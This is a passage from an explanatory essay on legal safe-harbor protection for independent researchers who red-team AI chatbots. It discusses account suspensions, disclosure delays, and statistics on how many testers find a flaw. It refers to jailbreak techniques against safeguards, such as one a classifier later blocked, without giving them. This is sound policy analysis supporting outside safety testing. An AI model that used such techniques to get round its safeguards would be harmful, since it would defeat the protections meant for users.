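The legal promise would give little protection to a criminal who asked a chatbot for ransomware and, if caught, called it research. Longpre and colleagues tie protection to what a person did, so he would have to show that he reported what he found, kept it confidential and harmed nobody. Using the ransomware would still be a crime.

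Judging conduct afterward works less well for accounts, because a company that waits to find out whether a user is honest may keep giving them harmful answers in the meantime. Registration makes this problem much smaller. If a company's monitoring flags 10,000 accounts in a month and 20 belong to registered researchers, the company can suspend the other 9,980 as before. It needs to look closely only at the 20, and can call their institutions. Someone could still steal a researcher's key or join a university under false pretenses, but either would be harder than opening an ordinary account.

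Another worry is that researchers would publish techniques that attackers could copy. The usual 90-day delay before publication addresses this if the company can fix the flaw in time. About three weeks after Amazon called the White House, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. Other weaknesses may take longer to fix, especially if the only quick fix would block many harmless requests. Researchers could then publish the model, date, success rate and effort without the technique. GAO withheld its prompts and still told the public that four chatbots had failed.

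A fixed limit on how long publication can be delayed also matters. Anthropic sets no deadline for the written confirmation that researchers need before they can publish. Without a deadline, a company that never fixed a flaw could in principle keep it secret indefinitely. The European limit of 30 business days prevents this in most cases, except for findings that would seriously increase the danger.

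Companies might also object that they need the power to suspend accounts quickly. The 2024 draft leaves them most of that power, since they could suspend anyone who hadn't registered, whose requests didn't fit the plan, or who still worried them after a review. Researchers have more reason to complain that "reasonable efforts" is too vague to rely on.

Registration also tells the company who the testers are, so their results may not show how it treats users it doesn't know. Researchers could instead register with an independent body that keeps their names secret. If the company suspended one of them, the body would reveal that researcher's registration, and the company would reinstate the account. The suspension would count as a test result, and the researcher could keep working.

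Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these objections deserve a fuller answer and that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

### The effect on different kinds of claim

Claims about the safeguards of a released product have the most to gain, partly because more people would test them. If each tester has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of ten finds it is

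1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

and with 50 testers it is about 92%. This assumes that they work independently. According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers wait to see what others get away with and then imitate them, so the real gain would be smaller at first. Protection might also change what people study, since some researchers now choose milder topics to avoid trouble.

Testers could also work for longer. If a company suspends an account after 150 harmful requests, all of which the model refused, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the model complies with fewer than 2% of such requests, by the rule of three. If the model refused all of 3,000 requests, that limit would fall to 0.1%. Protection from suspension would also let the tester repeat the tests after an update and compare the results.

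Researchers who didn't fear a ban would be more likely to publish results the company dislikes. If five teams attack a safeguard and the only one that succeeds stays silent, readers see four failures and think the safeguard is stronger than it is. Evaluators who work with a company may not be free to correct this. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's evaluators can publish their own tests of a released model without approval but need permission to publish results of tests they ran before the release. Google DeepMind has the final say over what its model cards and technical reports include about outside tests.

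A safe harbor would matter less for testing claims about which model an API serves. These tests cost little and can use harmless prompts, so they rarely give a company a reason to ban anyone. The company's terms may still forbid automatic data collection or reverse engineering, as Stanford CRFM notes, and a safe harbor would remove any doubt about whether those rules cover an audit. It would not give testers the reference copy they need to verify a closed model.

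A safe harbor would help researchers check claims about training by looking for traces of training data in a model's outputs. With one, Southen could have finished his work on Midjourney without paying for new accounts. But a safe harbor wouldn't give outsiders access to training records, so they still couldn't confirm that a company had never penalized a model's written reasoning.

A safe harbor would not make claims about internal use easier to check. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no public accounts for a safe harbor to protect. Outsiders can test unreleased or internal systems only when a company gives them access. In May 2025, Anthropic gave invited bounty participants access to an unreleased safeguard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) says Anthropic also gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research the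 same level of access as an employee. A promise not to punish testers can't replace this kind of access, but it could make people who have it more willing to report unfavorable findings.

### Evidence from ordinary security research

Many organizations already make similar promises to people who look for ordinary software flaws. GitHub treats research that follows its policy as authorized and allows limited exceptions to its site rules. HackerOne, which sells the programs that include its safe harbors, names General Motors, John Deere and the UK Ministry of Defence among the organizations that offer one. These examples suggest that large organizations can accept such commitments, but they don't show how much additional research the promises produce. Ruth Appel, a coauthor of the 2025 proposal for coordinated flaw reporting, told Stanford HAI that such frameworks work well in cybersecurity,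 but her statement includes no figures.

Longpre and colleagues cite more direct evidence that legal threats deter research. In a 2023 news report, more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared that Elon Musk might sue. These accounts are self-reported and concern one social media company with an unusually combative owner. They make it plausible that a credible promise would bring some researchers back, but they don't show how many AI researchers would respond.

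Some groups, such as FAR.AI, already run large tests without waiting for companies to adopt a safe harbor. But FAR.AI also works for developers, and a graduate student who sent as many harmful requests might be treated differently. In a talk on the 2024 proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less prominent researchers worry about losing their accounts and perhaps their chance of a job at the companies they test. A safe harbor would not protect their job prospects.

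If AI developers adopted HackerOne's framework at different times, researchers could measure its effect by comparing changes in the number of valid reports:

effect = (change at companies that adopted it) − (change at companies that did not).

Suppose reports rise from 40 to 70 a year at companies that adopt safe harbor promises and from 40 to 55 at other companies. The estimated effect is 15 additional reports rather than 30, because half of the rise would probably have happened anyway. This estimate could be too high if the adopters also raised their prizes that year. The study should also count how many findings the researchers were able to publish, since a company could receive more reports without the public learning any more.
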